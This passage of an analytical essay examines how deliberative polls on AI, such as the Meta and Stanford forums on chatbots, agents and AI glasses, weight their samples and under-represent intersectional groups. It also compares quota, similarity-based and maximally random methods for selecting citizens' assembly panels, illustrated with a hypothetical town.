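YouGov's weights for the 2023 forum fell between these two methods. They matched the joint distribution of age and gender, so young women as a whole had the right weight. But they matched education separately, so young women who left school early could still have had too little. For the United States, Chang and colleagues describe an additional adjustment by gender, age, race and education together. With two categories for gender and four for each of the others, that makes 128 cells for 393 participants,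 or about three people per cell. A final round of raking then matched the four attributes one at a time. The weights did not account for disability or language, so the representation of any combination involving them depended on who happened to take part.

### What the polls on AI found

Meta and Stanford have repeated the exercise several times. The 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in four countries. The 2024 forum, on AI agents, had 887 participants in five other countries, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. A 2025 forum covered AI wearables, such as glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which Fishkin directs, compared the forums by the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

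| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

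Opinion became more favourable everywhere, though barely in South Africa. These figures do not subtract the change in the control groups, so they may overstate the effect of taking part. Chang and colleagues treat the four countries in the 2023 forum as four separate deliberations, so they don't need to decide how much a Brazilian should count compared with a German.

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on Colorado's law regulating algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists topics including AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

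Coloradans belong to both populations. If the lab had pooled the two samples without weighting them, Coloradans would have made up at least a fifth of the total, although they are less than 2% of Americans. That might suit a decision about Colorado's own law, which affects them most, but it would misrepresent national opinion. Separate samples let a reader examine either population without giving Coloradans too much weight in the national figure.

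The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks for a user. The companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Another forum is due in 2026.

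According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but wanted an agent to ask users about their preferences instead of inferring them from location or language. Asking also works better for people in overlapping groups. An agent that went only by the fact that a user spoke the minority language might recommend the interpreter at the town hall, even if the user lived too far away to visit.

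#### The wearables forum

The most detailed recent results, published in June 2026, come from the forum on wearables, which the lab and Meta held in November 2025. It had 319 American participants. In a parallel forum, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported separately, 261 people took part in India. The American results include these:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
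|---|---|---|
| Users should control when AI glasses process and record their surroundings | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| AI glasses should always process their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% |

Part of the change comes from people who had no opinion at first. On user control, the share who did not know or did not answer fell from 10% to 2%. Among the rest, support rose from 81% to 87%, about half the rise in the headline figures.

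Opposition to glasses that are always on rose from 55% to 73%, mostly because of worries about privacy. But participants made an exception for accessibility, because such glasses could help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings, for example by reading text aloud, without their having to keep giving permission. The discussions revealed a need that few people have, but the survey question covered everyone's glasses. A company that looked only at the percentages might drop a feature that participants wanted for blind users. A second question, about always-on processing as an accessibility setting, would have avoided this without giving anyone extra weight.

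### Why the polls say little about intersections

The lab compared American participants' answers about wearables by gender, age, education and type of area, one attribute at a time. Chang and colleagues did the same in 2023 for gender, age, education and use of chatbots. Neither analysis examined combinations such as older rural women.

Overlapping groups can be very small, which is a good reason for caution. In the wearables forum, 24.3% of the Americans lived in rural areas and 4.3% had not finished high school. If the two attributes were unrelated, about three of the 319 participants would have had both.

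Suppose a national sample has 250 people, roughly what each country would have had if the Industry-Wide Forum's participants were evenly split. A group with 5% of the population would have about 12 members in it. For a group of n people, half of whom support a proposal, the margin of error in percentage points is about

100 × 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

The margin of error is six points for all 250 people but 28 for the 12, so a result of 50% among the 12 would be compatible with anything from 22% to 78%. Cutting the group's margin to ten points would take 96 members, and therefore a national sample of about 1,900. Unequal weights widen the margins further. Changes of opinion can be easier to measure than levels because the organisers survey the same people twice, but with only 12 people they can still detect only a large shift.

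Even a single attribute can produce tiny groups. Chang and colleagues report that Spanish participants with only a primary education were 30 to 40 percentage points less supportive than others of chatbots giving predictable rather than edgy answers. These participants were about 1% of a sample of 414, or roughly four people, so one person with a different view would have changed their figure by about 25 points.

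A developer interested in a particular intersection could recruit extra people from it, as Rastogi and colleagues did for their image ratings, and then reduce their weight when calculating the national result. Pooling several polls would also help if the organisers asked the same question each time.

### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

Governments have used citizens' assemblies to consider contested subjects, such as abortion in Ireland. Organisers invite a large random sample of people, then choose a panel at random from those who volunteer, subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 100 might have to include exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 graduates.

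Quotas for women and for young people do not secure places for young women, since all the young members could be men. In general, if a panel of k people has a members of one group and b of another, the number who belong to both is at least

a + b − k,

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the town sets up a panel of ten with seven urban residents and eight majority-language speakers. At least five members must then be urban majority-language speakers, because 7 + 8 − 10 = 5. For the three rural residents and two minority-language speakers, the formula gives −5, which guarantees nothing. Quotas on two attributes can thus guarantee seats to the overlap of two large groups, but never to the overlap of two groups that each have less than half the panel.

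Organisers could guarantee seats to overlapping groups by setting a quota for every combination of attributes, but the combinations can far outnumber the seats on a typical panel. Six attributes with three values each make 3⁶, or 729, combinations, as Kalaycı and Micha (2026) point out in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*. Organisers can set quotas for some combinations, but Ebadian and Micha (2024) note in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that joint quotas for gender and race plus a separate quota for income might still leave out high-income Black women.

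Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't fix the problem either. Suppose all 100 residents volunteer, and the council tosses a coin to choose between two kinds of panel. One kind has five urban majority-language speakers, three rural majority-language speakers and two urban minority-language speakers. The other has seven urban majority-language speakers, one rural majority-language speaker and two rural minority-language speakers. Both meet the quotas, and if the council draws at random within each of these four groups, every resident has exactly a 10% chance of selection. Yet half the time the panel has no rural minority-language speakers.

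### Choosing panels without a quota for every cell

Researchers have proposed choosing people by how similar they are, making the choice as random as the quotas allow, and spreading representation over several panels. The table shows the first two proposals and some simpler methods applied to a panel of ten from the town.

| Method | Chance of no rural minority-language speaker |
|---|---|
| Random selection, no quotas | 33% |
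| Quotas for residence and language, equal individual chances | Up to 50%, depending on the lottery |
| Quotas for residence and language, all valid panels equally likely | 18% |
| Proportional selection by similarity on residence and language | 0% |

Ebadian and Micha measure how similar people are on attributes such as age, income and education. Their standard, the core, entitles any set of people to choose a share of the panel equal to their share of the population. A panel meets the standard if no set of people could use that entitlement to choose members whom all of them would find more similar to themselves than the actual panel. This protects similar people in the way that some voting rules protect like-minded voters, and nobody has to list the groups in advance.

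Their method draws a circle around every person and widens all the circles at the same rate. Whenever a circle contains n/k people who are not yet in a group, those people form a group, and a lottery gives one of them a seat. In the town, n/k is 10 for a panel of ten. If distance is the number of attributes on which two people differ, the ten rural minority-language speakers are at distance zero from one another, so they form a group immediately. On a panel of five, a group needs 20 people. The circles would widen until the ten rural speakers joined the ten urban minority-language speakers, and the lottery would give their shared seat to a rural speaker half the time.

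The method gives everyone an equal chance of selection, but it satisfies the core only approximately. No group could use the seats it is entitled to to make every member more than six times closer to the panel, and Ebadian and Micha prove that no method with equal chances can guarantee a factor below two. The approximation does no harm to people who are identical on all the chosen attributes, such as the ten in this example. A larger difficulty is choosing how to measure the distance between people. If the council also counted age when choosing a panel of ten, the method might group young rural minority-language speakers with young urban ones, and the rural speakers would no longer be sure of a seat. The method also assumes that organisers can draw from the whole population, so Ebadian and Micha discuss how to adapt it to a pool of volunteers.

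*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In principle, organisers could do this by drawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The algorithm instead counts the valid ways to complete a panel and chooses members with probabilities that match those counts.

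Standard methods, such as the Leximin algorithm, aim to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas and the pool allow. But they choose among relatively few panels, so whether one volunteer is selected can depend heavily on whether another is. When de Azevedo and Gölz compared methods on 39 real assembly lotteries, Leximin scored 0.823 on a normalised count of the different combinations of attributes on a panel, and their method scored 0.914. A version of their method that aimed for the same individual chances as Leximin scored 0.910, so the greater variety did not come from treating volunteers less equally.

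They also tested what happens when organisers forget an attribute. They removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked how often the panels still met them. For many attributes, the standard methods never produced a panel that met the removed quotas, because they chose from only a few panels and none of those met them. Maximum randomness gave every valid panel some chance of being selected.

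The simplest version gives volunteers less equal chances of selection than Leximin does. Across 47 lotteries, the person least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. The version that aims for Leximin's chances reduces this inequality but takes longer to run. Both versions improve diversity, but this does not guarantee proportional representation, since a panel could include many combinations of attributes and still have too few rural minority-language speakers.

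Some assemblies are permanent and replace their members regularly, as in the German-speaking community of Belgium since 2019. Kalaycı and Micha propose measuring representation across successive panels. In their example, one group has half the population, another has a quarter, and two more have an eighth each. On each panel of four, the first group gets two seats and the second gets one. The last seat goes to one of the two smallest groups on the first panel and to the other on the next. In the town, rural minority-language speakers would be due one seat across two successive panels of five.

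A series of panels can provably be approximately representative while everyone has the same chance of serving at some point. If only the combined membership of the panels so far has to be representative, the approximation stays within a constant factor however many panels there are. If each panel must be representative too, the factor in the proof grows exponentially with the number of panels.

A seat on a later panel is a poor substitute for a seat on the first when the panels discuss different subjects. If the first panel decides how the town's assistant handles languages and the second decides about parking, rural minority-language speakers could get their seat after the decision that matters most to them. The council could put the same subject to both panels, or consult the missing group separately before the first panel reports.

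### Whom people see as representing them

All these methods require someone to choose the attributes. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (September 2026), Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues asked members of the British public which attributes matter to them. In the first survey, 1,151 people repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would better represent them. The profiles showed gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region, plus party affiliation for a general assembly or concern about climate change for a climate assembly. In a second survey of 576 people, the profiles showed both party affiliation and climate concern.

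Each imaginary member had a 50% chance of matching the respondent on each attribute, so the researchers could estimate how much a mismatch reduced the chance of being chosen. Party mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when party was hidden, but party mattered more when the profiles showed both. Age and region generally came next, while type of area and disability had smaller effects.

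These are averages over all respondents. The average effect for disability could be small even if the effect among disabled people was large, because they were presumably a minority of the sample. For the general assembly, a mismatch in gender reduced the chance of selection by 12.4 percentage points among women and 4.6 among men, and a mismatch in age reduced it by 20.8 points among people aged 16 to 29. Kalayci and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because they did not formally test the differences between groups.

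The study does not show whether young women especially want to be represented by young women, because it estimates the effect of each attribute averaged over the others, and even its most flexible model leaves out interactions between different attributes. That model predicted 73.8% of new respondents' choices for the general assembly, compared with 72.5% for a weighted distance, which selection by similarity needs, and 66.6% for counting matching attributes. The weighted distance is a reasonable approximation, but it gets more than a quarter of choices wrong. It also has to be symmetric, but people's judgments were not. Respondents who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred members who were too, while those who were fairly concerned had no comparable preference for their own level over a higher one.

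Kalayci and colleagues then tested whether ordinary quotas would produce a panel balanced on climate concern. They used Leximin to draw panels of 40 from their first group of respondents and measured what share of each panel would have to change for its mix of views to match the whole group's.

| Quotas | Seats out of 40 that would have to change |
|---|---|
| None, random selection | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic attributes | 3.8 |
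| Demographics and party | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Party and climate concern are moderately related, but a party quota barely helped to represent climate concern. A council that wants a particular interest represented on its panel should therefore not assume that quotas for related attributes will achieve this. In the phone interpreter case, it would need a quota for people who are both rural and minority-language speakers or, closer to the actual need, one for people who cannot use the existing services.

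Quotas for opinions rely on what volunteers report about themselves, and volunteers can misstate their concern about the climate more easily than their age. Adding eight party categories and four levels of concern also multiplies the number of cells by 32. People may want different things from an individual member than from a whole panel. One respondent thought ethnicity, gender and disability irrelevant to who represented them personally, "apart from ensuring that there is representation from these groups". The study's questions were about individual members, so its results are weak evidence for replacing demographic quotas with political ones.

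### What happens when the groups talk

A group can have its full share of a sample and still be absent from most of the small-group discussions. Suppose 12 of 250 participants belong to a particular intersectional group, and organisers randomly divide the participants into 25 rooms of ten. About 15 rooms will have no member of the group, and each member has about a two-in-three chance of being the only one in their room. Mansbridge's reasons for wanting more than one representative apply here, since a lone member may hesitate to voice an unpopular view.

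Organisers could put the 12 into six rooms in pairs, but then 19 rooms would have none. They could also let members of the group meet separately before joining mixed rooms, as *STELA* did with its participants. The expert sessions could also help, because a question from one room reaches everybody. However, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that participants on Stanford's platform rank the questions for the experts. If only one person in a room needs a phone interpreter, her question may rank below nine people's questions about cost.

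Stanford's platform uses software to limit how much talkative people dominate the discussion. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have not volunteered to speak, and intervenes if someone is uncivil. Turns go to individuals, so a person in two groups does not get two turns, but she may have to explain two unfamiliar problems in the time that others spend on one.

Over 90% of the American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, and a majority said they had learned a lot about people different from themselves. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much each group spoke or whether others listened. A group making up 5% of the sample would have had 16 members, and all of them could have disagreed that everyone had the opportunity to take part without bringing agreement below 90%. A fifth of participants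 also thought the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

It is less clear whether mixed discussion changes which group membership people think from, as when someone arrives thinking as a rural resident and leaves thinking as a parent. Differences between subgroups shrank in some cases and grew in others. In the wearables forum, urban, suburban and rural participants differed significantly on ten proposals before the discussions and on two afterwards, but the number of proposals with significant differences by education rose from one to seven. No pairwise comparison between types of area or levels of education was significant, so some of these changes may be due to chance. In 2023, chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together, while young and older Spaniards moved apart on whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

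*DeliberationBench* reports that deliberative polls can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic ones that are mainly about identity. Deliberation may therefore bring people together more easily on a helpline's opening hours than on which language the town's assistant should greet them in.

These shifts don't show which membership a participant had in mind. A rural woman who changes her answer may have listened to other women, to other rural residents or to an expert. Comparing participants with the control group can't separate these explanations, because the control group had neither the briefing nor the discussion. Transcripts might help, but *Beyond Polarization* could not match those from the 2023 forum to the survey questions, so it used that forum only to study overall changes in opinion. For evidence on how opinions change, it relied on transcripts from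 another event, which had no control group.

The town council could test this more directly by giving everyone the same briefing, then randomly assigning some rural minority-language speakers to rooms where they were the only such speaker and others to rooms with another. Before and after the discussion, each person would privately write down what they needed from the assistant and why. If those who were the only such speaker mentioned the phone interpreter in their notes but not in the room, the council would know that the discussion had suppressed a need it was supposed to bring out. The town has only ten such residents, so the council would have to run the test with other towns.
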